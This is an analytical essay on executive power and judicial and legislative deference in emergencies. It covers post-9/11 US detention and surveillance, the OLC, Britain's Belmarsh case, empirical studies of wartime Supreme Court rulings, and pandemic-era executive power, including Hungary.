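For a lasting threat, Holmes recommends what he calls second-order rules, which govern how people decide rather than what they do. "Always wash your hands" is a first-order rule, and "get a second opinion before major surgery" is a second-order one. Even if a legislature cannot say in advance when the government should detain someone without charge, it can set the steps officials must take first, which makes a mistake less likely and easier to undo.

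Holmes thinks such rules matter because most hard choices in counterterrorism trade one kind of security against another. If the FBI chases every flimsy tip, it neglects better leads. If the CIA sends most of its Arabic speakers to Iraq, it takes them away from other work. Officials who don't have to explain themselves can overlook these tradeoffs. The idea of a balance between liberty and security makes them easier to overlook, because it suggests that any loss of liberty must bring some safety.

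Posner replies that the nurses' script is an example of the old choice between rules and standards. Under a rule such as a speed limit, drivers need to consider only their speed, while under a standard such as "drive carefully" they have to consider the weather, the traffic and their own skill. Rules work for situations that recur, because legislators can learn from experience and a good rule applies to enough cases to justify the effort of writing it. Standards work for unusual situations. In September 2001 the government did not know how many more attackers were in the country or what they planned, so in Posner's view it had no useful script and had to improvise.

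The government could not take its time writing new rules, as doctors do, because it feared another attack and had to rely on secret information. Terrorists also benefit greatly from learning how the government watches and questions people, whereas patients have no reason to outwit a hospital's protocol. Posner also points out that the Bush administration liked protocols and imposed them on its subordinates. He cites a legal memorandum on waterboarding that allowed interrogators to restrict a prisoner's air for 20 to 40 seconds before letting him take three or four full breaths.

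The example hurts Posner's case more than it helps. The memorandum made interrogators consistent, but it did not lead anyone outside the executive to ask whether they should be doing this at all. Holmes wanted a second opinion on that kind of question. Posner accepts that the executive wrote these protocols alone, and calls this the problem, "if it was a problem".

Posner is more convincing about the first weeks. A government that does not know whether another attack is coming has to act before Congress can contribute much. But the argument weakens as the government learns. He acknowledges this in a footnote written about ten years after the attacks, where he says that if al-Qaeda struck again the next day, the case for deference would be weaker because the government now knew more about the group. By that reasoning, a court should require more justification for a measure in its third year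 than in its third week, even if the danger is unchanged.

### Whether the executive really does better

Fisher asks why executive action should start with a presumption in its favour. He lists three cases in which presidents were wrong about facts within their supposed expertise. Truman thought China would stay out of the Korean War if American forces went north. Lyndon Johnson escalated the war in Vietnam after reports of a second attack in the Gulf of Tonkin, which had not happened. George W. Bush justified invading Iraq with false claims about weapons and links to al-Qaeda.

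The lawyer Aziz Huq makes a similar objection in *Foolish Deference* (2007). He writes that an executive branch may be full of experts, but a president need not use them well, and that George W. Bush had diverted resources from the places where al-Qaeda's leaders were hiding. Huq also suspects that there is slack. Congress was still considering the proposals of the official commission on the September 2001 attacks almost three years after the commission reported.

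The defenders' best answer is that their claim is comparative. *How Much Deference Should the President Get in Times of Crisis?*, a sympathetic post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, summarises it as a claim about averages, so a list of presidential blunders cannot refute it. Critics would have to show that judges or legislators would have done better, and Fisher's examples do not, since Congress voted to support the wars in Vietnam and Iraq.

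But the defenders of deference have not shown that the executive chooses better on average either. Posner and Vermeule say that as lawyers they have no experience of optimal security policy and no opinion about the merits of particular measures. If they can't tell which measures were good, they can't know that the executive chooses better. They give reasons to expect it, but they rely on the presumption of validity in place of evidence.

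Judges are also better able to review security decisions than the argument assumes. Huq points to the special panel of American judges who issue warrants in national security cases, and to a Canadian Supreme Court decision that struck down a system of indefinite detention and discussed how courts could gain expertise or borrow it from advisers. Such arrangements, like the security-cleared lawyers who interested Dyzenhaus, reduce the information gap without making secrets public.

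Deference based on the executive's superior information should also depend on its honesty. *Manufactured Emergencies*, an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*, proposes that officials lose deference whenever there is reason to believe they are lying about an emergency or have grossly exaggerated it. This proposal is compatible with the weak form of the thesis but harder to reconcile with the strong form, because a judge who looks only for a rational basis may never examine the facts closely enough to discover the lie.

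### Lawyers inside the executive

Some writers hope to restrain the executive without losing its speed and secrecy by placing the check within the executive branch. The American example is the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the president and executive agencies on what the law allows. Jack Goldsmith, who ran the office under George W. Bush, argues that it can constrain a president. Ackerman regards it as a rubber stamp and has called for new institutions to review the executive.

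Posner thinks that the Office of Legal Counsel mostly extends presidential power. When a policy is barely legal but looks illegal to Congress, approval from lawyers with a reputation for honesty removes much of the opposition, so the president can do something he otherwise could not. The lawyers will refuse a policy that is barely illegal, but he keeps consulting them only because he expects to gain more than he loses. If they refuse too often, he can stop asking. He also usually receives unfavourable advice orally, so Congress may never learn of it.

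The evidence that the Office of Legal Counsel restrains presidents is thin. Posner reports the law professor Trevor Morrison's finding that 79 percent of the office's written opinions approved the president's position, 13 percent rejected it and 8 percent were mixed. Written opinions understate the refusals, since the office often delivers these orally. On national security, Posner could find only four documented, unclassified refusals in the office's history. In one, in 2011, the office's head told President Obama that continuing the military operation in Libya would violate the War Powers Act, which limits military action without the approval of Congress. Obama relied on more favourable advice from other government lawyers and continued the operation.

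Posner admits that this evidence cannot show whether the office constrains the president weakly or enables him weakly. His theory also allows for real restraint in particular cases. He compares the office to contract law, which lets people borrow money only because a court will make them repay it. Similarly, a president who relies on his lawyers' credibility must sometimes accept their refusal or lose the benefit of that credibility.

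The main difficulty is the one Madison identified, because the president chooses these advisers and can ignore them. Hamilton similarly objected that a president's council was almost always "a cloak to his faults", and an opinion from friendly lawyers can also hide a president's faults. The strongest counterexample is Bush's surveillance programme, which operated without approval from the court that normally authorises such spying. The office declared it illegal, senior Justice Department officials threatened to resign, and Bush arguably abandoned it as a result. The threat probably worked because mass resignations would have alerted Congress, the press and the voters, so even this internal check depended on how outsiders might react.

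## Did Congress and the courts stand down after September 2001?

Posner and Vermeule's main recent example of deference is the American response to the 11 September 2001 attacks. Posner accepts that Congress objected to harsh interrogation and withheld some of the powers the government wanted. But he says nobody disputes that the courts gave the executive "a nearly free pass" for at least the first five to seven years. Dating each vote and ruling gives a more complicated picture.

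### What Congress granted and refused in 2001

Congress passed two major laws within seven weeks of the attacks. The Authorization for Use of Military Force let the president use "all necessary and appropriate force" against whoever he determined had carried out or aided the attacks, or had harboured those who did. The Patriot Act widened the government's powers to search, wiretap and trace money.

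| | Force authorization | Patriot Act |
|---|---|---|
| Executive's draft | Sent to the Senate on 12 September | Public by 19 September |
| Final passage | 14 September | 25 October |
| Days between them | 2 | 36 |
| House vote | 420 to 1 | 357 to 66 |
| Senate vote | 98 to 0 | 98 to 1 |

Congress did not surrender as fully as these majorities suggest. Vermeule (2008), in *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7*, compared the laws with the drafts and found that the White House had asked for much more. Its draft authorization would have let the president use force to "deter and pre-empt any future acts of terrorism or aggression", and he might never have needed to ask Congress for such authority again. Congressional leaders limited the law to those responsible for the September attacks and those who harboured them, and refused to let the president spend whatever he thought necessary against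 terrorism. Minutes before the vote, Senate leaders rejected a White House request to add the words "in the United States", which would have expressly allowed him to use military force at home.

Congress resisted some of the powers the administration sought in the Patriot Act. The administration wanted the attorney general to be able to detain any foreigner indefinitely on national security grounds, without review by a judge. The Republican-controlled House Judiciary Committee refused to proceed with the bill. The final law allowed detention for seven days and gave detainees a right to judicial review. Dick Armey, the Republican leader in the House, introduced sunset clauses that would end many of the more controversial powers in December 2005.

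Vermeule explains these concessions as the result of bargaining. Urgency puts pressure on legislators but also on the president, who will take most of the blame if the talks fail and a second attack follows. Each legislator will take only a small share. When a White House negotiator objected to the sunset clauses, Senate Democratic leader Tom Daschle asked whether the president would veto the bill, and the negotiator had to say no. So although fear of blame makes a single judge cautious, it can leave a large legislature room to resist.

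This is good evidence that Congress didn't simply approve what it received, but weaker evidence of how much power the executive ended up with, because a government that expects to bargain may ask for more than it wants. Vermeule acknowledges this, though he thinks officials are more likely to reveal what they really want in an emergency.

He also measures Congress's resistance by the text of the laws, which the executive later found ways around. The executive had little need for the Patriot Act's seven-day detention power because it could hold foreigners on immigration charges. The Justice Department's inspector general counted 762 people held that way in the eleven months after the attacks. In 2006 the Justice Department argued that the force authorization had implicitly allowed the government to intercept Americans' international calls without a warrant. A few weeks earlier, Daschle had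 protested in an article titled *Power We Didn't Grant* that the Senate had refused to give the president authority inside the country.

Presidents of both parties have since used the 2001 authorization in Syria, Yemen and Somalia, and Donald Trump invoked it in 2025 to strike Islamic State targets in Nigeria, according to Hindustan Times' *How counterterrorism has empowered Donald Trump's imperial presidency*. The Islamic State did not exist in 2001. Congress fought over the wording before the vote, but afterward mostly left presidents to decide what it meant.

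### The detention cases

Congress played no part in the first major decision about prisoners. On 13 November 2001, President George W. Bush ordered the military to detain foreigners he had reason to believe were terrorists and to try them before military commissions. The order also barred them from seeking a remedy in any court. In January 2002 the military began to bring prisoners to its base at Guantanamo Bay in Cuba, partly because government lawyers thought American judges had no jurisdiction there. A federal appeals court agreed in March 2003.

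The Supreme Court first ruled on these detentions 33 months after the attacks. Over the next four years, the government lost on its central claims in four cases.

| Case | What the Court decided | What the government or Congress did next |
|---|---|---|
| *Rasul v. Bush*, 28 June 2004 (6 to 3) | Federal judges can hear habeas corpus petitions from Guantanamo. | Nine days later the Pentagon set up military panels to review each prisoner's status. In December 2005 Congress barred new petitions and allowed only a limited appeal. |
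| *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld*, 28 June 2004 (no single majority opinion) | The military may hold an American captured in Afghanistan, but he must have a fair chance to contest the facts before a neutral decision-maker. | The government sent Yaser Hamdi to Saudi Arabia in October 2004 on condition that he give up his citizenship. |
| *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld*, 29 June 2006 (5 to 3) | Bush's military commissions violated military law and the Geneva Conventions. | In October 2006 Congress authorised new commissions and closed the courts to pending petitions as well. |
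| *Boumediene v. Bush*, 12 June 2008 (5 to 4) | Guantanamo prisoners have a constitutional right to habeas corpus, and the limited appeal was no adequate substitute. | Congress did not close the courts again, but from 2009 it restricted the government's power to move prisoners out of Guantanamo. |

In *Hamdi*, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that a state of war "is not a blank check for the President". But a majority of the justices also read the 2001 authorization as permission to detain enemy fighters, although it does not mention detention. On the same day, the Court avoided the harder question of whether the military could hold a citizen arrested in the United States. Federal agents had arrested José Padilla in Chicago and the military was holding him, but the justices dismissed his case by 5 to 4 because his lawyer had sued in the wrong district. The government moved him into the civilian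 courts before the justices could take up the issue again.

Congress sided with the executive after *Rasul* and again after *Hamdan*. It resisted on one point, banning cruel and degrading treatment of prisoners in 2005 against the White House's wishes. But the Military Commissions Act of 2006 passed by 65 to 34 in the Senate and 250 to 170 in the House, and Vermeule notes that the administration got almost everything it proposed. The president gave up less in bargaining than in 2001, even though more legislators voted no.

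This fits poorly with the view that legislatures defer out of fear and recover as it fades. Vermeule offers it as possible support for his view that the circumstances of an emergency can also restrain the executive, though he warns that the administration may have asked for less in 2006. The Court had also changed the choice before Congress. *Hamdan* rested largely on limits that Congress had set by statute, so the president went back to Congress for the authority he lacked, and Congress granted it. In Jackson's terms, he moved from the third category of presidential power to the first.

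### How many men the rulings freed

The military has held 780 men at Guantanamo, and 15 remained in September 2026, according to El Espectador's *El legado del 11-S*. Seven of them were awaiting trial and two had been convicted. The government had approved three others for transfer years earlier but had not moved them, and it was holding the last three without charge or any prospect of one.

Most prisoners who left Guantánamo did so because the executive decided to let them go. It had already transferred about 500 by the time of *Boumediene*. Trial judges afterwards ruled for roughly forty detainees, and appeals courts overturned some of those rulings. Even counting the overturned rulings, the courts ordered the release of only about one prisoner in twenty.

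Lakhdar Boumediene was among those who benefited. A judge ordered his release in November 2008, and he flew to France the following May, more than seven years after his arrest. The government no longer claimed that seventeen Uighur prisoners, members of a mostly Muslim people from western China, were enemies, but it would not send them to China, where they faced persecution. An appeals court overturned an order to release them into the United States, so they had to wait for other countries to take them. Appeals judges also made it harder for prisoners to win by requiring trial judges to presume that the government's intelligence reports were accurately recorded.

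People who sued over their treatment did even worse. Macedonian officers seized Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen, because they mistook him for someone else, and the CIA held him for months in a secret prison in Afghanistan. American judges dismissed his lawsuit after the CIA's director said the case would reveal state secrets. One of his lawyers writes in *Legal legacy of 9/11 is a lack of accountability for the government* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) that judges also dismissed challenges to warrantless wiretapping and to missile strikes on American citizens without deciding whether the government had broken the law. He adds that the Supreme Court has still not decided whether indefinite detention without trial at Guantanamo is lawful.

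Federal judges have ruled against some of the surveillance, so he goes too far in writing that no court has ruled on the legality of any of these practices. But his description of torture and secret imprisonment is accurate, and what he describes comes close to the legal black hole that Dyzenhaus warned about.

### Surveillance and the case for secrecy

Congress and the courts cannot resist a programme they don't know about, so the surveillance programmes are the best test of whether they deferred to the executive after 2001 or were unaware of what it was doing.

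In October 2001, Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency to intercept international calls and emails of people in the United States whom it suspected of links to al-Qaeda. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 normally required an order for such surveillance from a special court that meets in secret. The agency also began collecting records of Americans' phone calls and internet messages in bulk. These records showed who had contacted whom and when, but not what they said.

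The White House briefed some congressional leaders and the presiding judge of the surveillance court on the programme, but told them to keep the information to themselves. In July 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, complained in a handwritten letter to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not evaluate the programme because he wasn't allowed to consult his staff or any lawyer. He kept a sealed copy of the letter but took no public action, and he knew too little about the programme to build a coalition against it.

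#### The revolt of March 2004

The first effective resistance came from the Justice Department. Goldsmith became head of the Office of Legal Counsel in October 2003 and concluded that the programme's bulk collection of internet records had no adequate legal basis. The president had to renew the programme every few weeks, usually with the attorney general's signature. In March 2004 Attorney General John Ashcroft was in intensive care, and his deputy, James Comey, refused to sign.

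On the evening of 10 March, two of Bush's senior aides went to the hospital to ask Ashcroft to sign instead, and he refused from his bed. Bush renewed the programme the next day without the department's approval. Comey and the director of the FBI prepared to resign, as did several others. Bush met Comey and the FBI director on 12 March and agreed to make changes.

The earlier suggestion that Bush abandoned the programme because of this revolt is too strong. The government stopped collecting internet records in bulk, but in July 2004 it persuaded the surveillance court to approve the collection under a different law. The warrantless interception of calls and emails continued until January 2007. The lawyers therefore interrupted one part of the programme for about four months and forced the president to find a better legal basis for his policy. The public knew nothing of this for almost two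 years.

#### What exposure changed

The *New York Times* revealed the warrantless interception in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the government's request. On the morning the story appeared, the Senate refused to end debate on renewing the Patriot Act, and several senators cited it. Congress renewed the act in March 2006 with modest changes and made most of the temporary powers permanent.

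In January 2007, the administration put the interception programme under the surveillance court. Congress gave it a temporary legal basis that August and passed the FISA Amendments Act in July 2008, by 293 to 129 in the House and 69 to 28 in the Senate. Section 702 of the amended law lets agencies require American companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The act also protected phone companies from lawsuits over their earlier cooperation. Once Congress knew about the programme, it legalised much of it and granted something close to the indemnity Gross described, except that the executive had never admitted breaking the law.

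Congress did eventually end the bulk collection of phone records. The surveillance court had approved it in 2006 under a section of the Patriot Act that allowed the FBI to demand business records relevant to an investigation, and it kept renewing the order. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, gave journalists one of these orders, covering the phone company Verizon. An official oversight board reported the following January that it could not find a case in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. President Obama announced changes to the program that month. In June 2015 Congress banned bulk collection, by 338 to 88 in the House and 67 to 32 in the Senate, and the collection stopped that November.

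Two court cases give the clearest evidence that secrecy mattered. In February 2013, the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 by 5 to 4 because the civil liberties groups that sued could not prove that the government would intercept their communications. In May 2015, a federal appeals court ruled that the phone-records programme had exceeded what Congress authorised. The judges could rule in the second case because the civil liberties groups that sued were Verizon customers, and a leaked order showed that the government was collecting their records.

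Secrecy explains the silence of most legislators, the ordinary courts and the public, but not the conduct of the people who knew. The surveillance court's judges read the government's applications and approved the phone-records programme for years. Members of the intelligence committees also knew about it, and most of them voted in 2011 to extend the law behind it, although Senator Ron Wyden warned in public that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government was interpreting that law. Those who approved it had either been persuaded that the programme was necessary or preferred not to oppose it. After programmes were exposed, Congress legalised one in 2008 and ended another in 2015. The second vote came after an independent body had found the programme to be of little use, which suggests that legislators needed evidence about its usefulness as well as knowledge of what the government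 was doing.

Secrecy is still a problem in the surviving programme. In March 2026 the surveillance court objected to search filters that let analysts retrieve Americans' messages without the required approvals and records, but it approved the surveillance for another year, according to *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*. The administration's own deadline for releasing the ruling passed in September.

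### Belmarsh

Britain faced the same threat under a different constitution. In December 2001, Parliament allowed the government to imprison foreigners indefinitely without trial if it suspected them of terrorism but could not deport them, for example because they would face torture at home. To do this, the government derogated from the right to liberty in the European Convention on Human Rights. It held many of the suspects in Belmarsh, a high-security prison in London.

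On 16 December 2004, the Law Lords, who then formed Britain's highest court, ruled against the government by 8 to 1. Most of them deferred to the government on whether there was an emergency, which they considered a political judgment, but found that the situation did not strictly require these measures. The government believed that some British citizens posed a similar threat and had not locked them up, so it could not show that it needed to lock up foreigners. Lord Hoffmann went further and denied that terrorism threatened the life of the nation. Vermeule quotes his remark that the real threat to it came "not from terrorism but from laws like these".

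British judges cannot strike down an act of Parliament, and the government could legally have ignored the ruling. Instead, Parliament replaced the scheme in March 2005 with control orders, which imposed curfews and other restrictions on suspects of any nationality. The government released the men from detention under these orders, though it arrested several again that August to deport them.

The Law Lords used the weak form of deference that Vermeule found in Holmes's opinions, and ended with a serious test. They could see without secret intelligence that the government was treating equally dangerous people differently. They ruled more than three years after the attacks and six months after *Rasul* and *Hamdi*, so the American justices were not unusually slow.

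Neither court's ruling stopped the government from asking for more power. After bombers killed 52 people in London in July 2005, Tony Blair's government asked Parliament to let the police hold terrorism suspects for 90 days without charge, up from 14. Forty-nine members of his own party helped defeat the proposal that November, and Parliament settled on 28 days. Vermeule counts this as a third case in which an executive got less than it wanted in an emergency. It is also an exception to Rossiter's picture of cabinet government.

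### What remained in late 2026

Congress gave the force authorization no end date, so it had not expired when Wells Dixon called for its repeal in September 2026, in *It's Time to Repeal the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force*. Goldsmith argues in *The 25th Anniversary of the 2001 AUMF* that it matters less than it did, partly because the United States holds few prisoners and some terrorist groups have weakened. His other reasons are that presidents now rely more on their own constitutional powers and that Congress has approved the continuing campaign against terrorists by other means. The authorization's declining importance is therefore weak evidence that presidents have given power back.

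Bush also proclaimed a national emergency on 14 September 2001, which let him call up military reservists, among other things. Presidents renewed it every year, and it was still in force in its twenty-fifth year. The National Emergencies Act requires both chambers of Congress to consider every six months whether to end an emergency, but they have never voted to end this one.

Congress did let Section 702 lapse under its sunset clause on 12 June 2026. A Senate vote to take up a renewal that the House had passed failed 47 to 52 on 5 June (Banner and Backbone, *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*). The House also rejected a three-week extension by 198 to 218. According to Locke Step's *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, House Democrats had refused any extension unless Trump withdrew his choice of acting intelligence director, while nineteen Republicans objected that the bill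 did not require a warrant to search for Americans' messages.

Surveillance continued after the lapse. The court's approval from March allows collection until 17 March 2027, and the new intelligence director, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the amount collected had not fallen substantially. In mid-November Congress was still deciding whether to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill. The sunset clause gave opponents leverage because the law would expire unless Congress renewed it, much as Ackerman intended with his escalator. But the court's annual approval remained in force after the statute expired, which removed most of the immediate pressure.

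### How long deference lasted and what ended it

How long deference lasted depended on the branch and the subject. The Supreme Court accepted the government's detention policy for 33 months and then ruled against parts of it four times in four years. Posner's figure of five to seven years fits better if deference means leaving the policies largely in place. Congress resisted in the autumn of 2001, helped the president against the Court in 2005 and 2006, and did not ban a major surveillance programme until 2015.

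Time alone didn't end deference. The Supreme Court heard Hamdi's case on 28 April 2004, and that evening CBS broadcast photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. The justices ruled two months later. Curry (2015), in *Armed Conflict, Presidential Power, and the Supreme Court*, links the rulings to armed conflict combined with falling public approval of the president. The scandal would also have increased the blame for upholding a needless measure. Phone-records surveillance ended after a leak, and Section 702 lapsed during a fight over an appointment.

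Posner describes a dispute over whether the courts' resistance made the executive change its policies, or whether the courts were responding to the same events that had already led it to moderate them. Some facts support the second view. The CIA last waterboarded a prisoner in March 2003, more than a year before *Rasul*. Most of the men who left Guantanamo before *Boumediene* did so without a court order. The FBI's searches for Americans' messages under Section 702 fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that Congress wrote the FBI's existing approval procedures into law in 2024. Congress may therefore have confirmed a reform that the FBI had already begun. However, the court's objection to unrecorded searches makes the later figures less reliable.

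Other facts strongly suggest that officials were reacting to the judges. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2014 report on the CIA's detention programme, the agency moved a handful of prisoners from a secret site at Guantanamo to other countries in early 2004 because the *Rasul* case was pending. After 2004 the military brought only about twenty more prisoners to the base. Bush moved fourteen CIA prisoners there in September 2006, two months after *Hamdan*, and asked Congress to authorise their trials.

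The CIA's transfers in 2004 show that a court can change a policy without restraining it, since the agency kept its prisoners but moved them beyond the judges' reach. Something similar may have happened on a larger scale. In 2010 an appeals court ruled that foreigners captured abroad and held at the American base at Bagram in Afghanistan could not seek habeas corpus. The prison's population grew to around 3,000 by 2012, while Guantanamo's shrank. The Harvard law professor Noah Feldman argues in Mint's *A quarter century after 9/11* that Obama replaced Bush's detention strategy with much more lethal drone strikes. But the war in Afghanistan had also intensified and armed drones had improved, so the rulings did not necessarily cause either change.

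To separate these explanations, researchers could compare monthly arrivals and releases at Guantanamo and Bagram before and after each ruling, allowing for the number of people captured. If *Rasul* and *Boumediene* changed policy, the figures for the two prisons should diverge soon after the rulings, whereas a general change in officials' views would appear at both. Cases in which a court ruled against a president who was still popular would also help, because public opinion could not explain his compliance. Internal records would be the most direct evidence of why officials changed course. The Senate report provided such evidence for the CIA's move in 2004, but the committee published only a summary of about 500 pages from a study of more than 6,000.

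## Do checks usually weaken in emergencies, and do they recover?

A handful of famous cases is a poor guide to how judges usually behave in a crisis. Scholars who think courts give way in wartime tend to cite *Korematsu*, and those who disagree cite *Youngstown*, which ended Truman's seizure of the steel mills. In *The Supreme Court During Crisis*, Epstein, Ho and colleagues (2005) objected that most of these writers did not explain how they had chosen their cases, and that some never compared them with peacetime ones. They likened omitting that comparison to studying whether smoking causes cancer by examining only smokers.

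### Rights claims in wartime

Their own study covers 3,344 civil rights and liberties cases that the US Supreme Court decided between its 1941 and 2001 terms. The Court heard about 23 percent of them while the United States was fighting in the Second World War, Korea, Vietnam, the Gulf or Afghanistan. For each case they recorded whether the person claiming a rights violation won.

Simply comparing wartime and peacetime win rates would mislead, because the justices who sat in wartime happened to be more liberal and most of the wartime cases came before 1975. Epstein and colleagues therefore used matching, pairing each wartime case with a peacetime case as similar as possible in the Court's political makeup, the lower court's ruling, the date and the amount of press attention.

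In cases that had nothing to do with the war, a claimant's chance of winning fell by about ten percentage points, with estimates ranging from 7 to 16 points depending on the method. The chance of winning fell most, by 13 points, for free speech and other First Amendment claims. It fell by 10 points for claims of discrimination and similar civil rights violations and by 8 for criminal defendants' claims, but did not fall for due process claims.

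In cases that arose from the war itself, such as those about the draft, war protests or the removal of Japanese Americans, the study found no detectable effect. This surprised the researchers, since nearly everyone who thinks courts defer in wartime expects the most deference in cases about the war. They suggest that in such cases the justices check whether Congress authorised what the executive did, rather than weighing liberty against security. *Hamdan*, which rested largely on limits set by Congress, fits this description.

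The explanation is plausible, but Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they derived it from the same data it explains. The finding it explains is also weak. Only 134 of the cases arose from a war, and only 62 remained after the closest matching. They write that a large effect would have shown up, but in a sample this small even a fall of twenty points would be missed more than half the time. The data therefore can't show whether the Court holds firm in war cases or gives way in them more than anywhere else.

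It is also unclear why a war should affect ordinary cases. Judges may consider how a ruling on, say, police searches would affect the fight against an enemy. Epstein and colleagues cite *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003), in which the Court upheld a law school's affirmative action programme partly because retired officers had argued that the armed forces needed a diverse officer corps. The case shows that security arguments can influence rulings on subjects other than war. But it is an awkward example, because the study's coding rules count a ruling for affirmative action as a victory for rights.

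### When the president has a stake in the case

Howell and Ahmed (2012), in *Voting For The President*, examined whether Supreme Court justices side with the president in wartime. They studied 2,193 cases from 1933 to 2007 in which the federal government, a cabinet member or the president was a party. Across all of these cases, war made no visible difference. The government won 63 percent of its cases in wartime and 65 percent in peacetime.

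Many of these cases, however, were routine disputes that no president cared about. To find the important ones, the researchers selected those argued in person by the solicitor general, who runs the government's litigation before the Supreme Court but usually leaves the argument to a subordinate, appearing in just under 13 percent of the cases. They then compared how the same justices voted in war and in peace, adjusting for who was president.

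In the cases that the solicitor general argued, justices were about 8 percentage points more likely to side with the government during a major war. This estimate narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance in the main analysis but meets it in an analysis that uses matching. Support for the government rose by 14 or 15 points in disputes over the meaning of a statute but did not rise in disputes over the Constitution.

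The table shows the main estimates from both studies, in percentage points. The last column gives the range of effects that the data don't rule out at the 95 percent level, calculated from the published standard errors.

| Cases | What the study measured | Change in wartime | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights claims unrelated to the war | Claimant's chance of winning | −10 | −16 to −4 |
| Rights claims arising from the war | Claimant's chance of winning | −1 | −25 to +23 |
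| All cases the solicitor general argued | Justices' support for the government | +8 | −2 to +18 |
| Those about statutes | Justices' support for the government | +15 | +1 to +29 |
| Those about the Constitution | Justices' support for the government | −4 | −22 to +14 |

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Many of the claimants in the first study were suing or defending themselves against states, so a wartime Court could rule against them more often without favouring the president. Epstein and colleagues also found that the Court does not favour the federal government in wartime when the government takes part in a case. Howell and Ahmed agree about ordinary government cases and differ only by singling out the few that matter to a president.

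Both results also fit the idea that wartime justices look to Congress. When a justice reads a statute generously in wartime, Congress can take back the president's added power by amending the statute, whereas a constitutional ruling may bind the government for generations. Jackson feared that judges would leave behind a precedent that lies about like a loaded weapon, and the division between statutory and constitutional cases suggests that they may be trying to avoid this.

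The first study found that First Amendment claims, nearly all of them constitutional, fared worse in wartime, while the second found no wartime shift in constitutional cases. The difference between state and federal defendants may explain this discrepancy, but neither study tests this. Howell and Ahmed also suggest that justices may choose their grounds strategically, relying on the Constitution when they want to rule against a wartime president and on a statute when they want to help him. If so, the difference between constitutional and statutory cases would partly reflect how justices write opinions rather than how much they defer.

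Lower courts may behave differently. Howell and Ahmed cite a study of federal appeals courts by Tom Clark, who found that judges in noncriminal cases were, if anything, more likely to rule against the government in wartime.

Counting wins and losses also misses what judges say in their opinions. Howell (2009), in *Wartime Judgments of Presidential Power*, reread three of the Court's best-known rebukes to presidents over war powers, *Milligan*, *Youngstown* and *Boumediene*. He found that even these opinions accept that war matters, and that they often hint that the result might have been different if the danger had been closer or the measure more important to the war effort. A president can therefore lose a case and still gain a useful concession. But Howell warns that justices may write such passages out of courtesy, to show that they understand the threat.

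### The pandemic across countries

When Covid-19 spread in 2020, governments all over the world faced the same emergency within a few weeks, which gave researchers an unusual chance to compare whole systems of checks. *The Bound Executive* (Ginsburg and Versteeg, 2020) surveyed 106 countries and recorded the legal basis of each government's response, whether courts or legislatures oversaw it, and whether regional or local governments pushed back.

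They concluded that emergency government was closer to Madison's ideal of strong checks than to the "Schmittian" picture of an executive that faces few legal limits. Courts insisted that governments follow proper procedure when declaring emergencies, reviewed restrictions on rights, and in some countries ordered governments to do more against the virus. Legislatures supervised the response and often wrote new laws for it. According to an early draft, 58 percent of the countries surveyed relied on legislation and 36 percent declared a state of emergency.

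This is strong evidence against the claim that checks always disappear in a crisis, but weaker evidence about how well they worked. The survey covers only the pandemic's first few months, and a legislature that passes a law may be restraining the government or simply handing it power. The survey probably would not have changed Schmitt's mind, since no country needed to suspend its entire legal order to impose restrictions such as closing restaurants. It counts more against later writers who extended his idea to emergencies in general.

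Other scholars found more to worry about in the same months. Bjørnskov and Voigt concluded in *This Time Is Different?* (2022) that many governments had used the pandemic as a pretext to restrict the press. In their chapter *Executive Overreach and Underreach in the Pandemic*, the law professors David Pozen and Kim Lane Scheppele also described the opposite failure, which they called executive underreach. They observed that a few leaders pursued autocratic agendas while some did almost nothing. Their main examples of underreach were Donald Trump and Brazil's Jair Bolsonaro.

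Underreach, when a leader refuses to act in a crisis, complicates the survey's result. If a president does not want emergency powers, the checks on him will look strong because nobody has to stop him from taking them. Rival institutions can also do less about underreach than about overreach. A court can strike down a curfew, for example, but it cannot easily run a testing programme. Regional governments could do more in federations such as Brazil and the United States, where they could impose their own measures when the national government would not.

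### Hungary

Hungary alarmed people most. The government declared a "state of danger" in March 2020. On 30 March parliament voted by 137 to 53 for an act that let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's government rule by decree for as long as the state of danger lasted. The act also suspended by-elections and made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to spread false information that hampered the response to the epidemic.

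The legislature debated the act, voted on it and kept the right to withdraw the authorisation. But Orbán's party and its ally held two thirds of the seats, so the right was a weak check, because using it required votes from his own supporters. A count of countries that relied on legislation would group an act like this with one that narrows the government's request.

Parliament ended the state of danger in June 2020, after about three months, which Orbán's defenders took as proof that critics had exaggerated. But at the same time it created a new "health crisis" status, which the government could declare without parliament's approval and use to govern by decree. In November the government declared a second state of danger over the pandemic. In May 2022 parliament amended the constitution to allow a state of danger over a war in a neighbouring country, and the government immediately declared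 one over the war in Ukraine.

Hungary's checks had weakened before the pandemic, so its case does not show that the pandemic removed them. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that rates political systems, no longer classed Hungary as a democracy in its March 2020 report. Orbán had spent the previous ten years rewriting the constitution, filling the constitutional court and bringing much of the press under friendly owners. The emergency gave more power to a government whose rivals were already weak.

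### Was the pandemic a fair test?

Ginsburg and Versteeg limit their claim by distinguishing pandemics from national security crises, which they say are the source of the usual theories of emergency power. They argue that an executive is structurally more bound in a pandemic because the crisis moves slowly, the relevant information is spread among hospitals, laboratories and local officials, and the national government needs local governments to carry out its measures. Their 2020 abstract said that the usual theories "are ill-suited" to other emergencies, but the abstract of the published version, *The Bound Executive* (2021), says only that they "may be".

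On Madison's account, the pandemic favoured checks for two reasons. The executive's rivals could judge the danger, because infection and death counts were public and many experts worked outside the government. They also had a motive to object, because lockdowns closed the businesses, schools and churches of legislators' own voters, whereas the detentions after September 2001 fell mostly on foreigners who could not vote.

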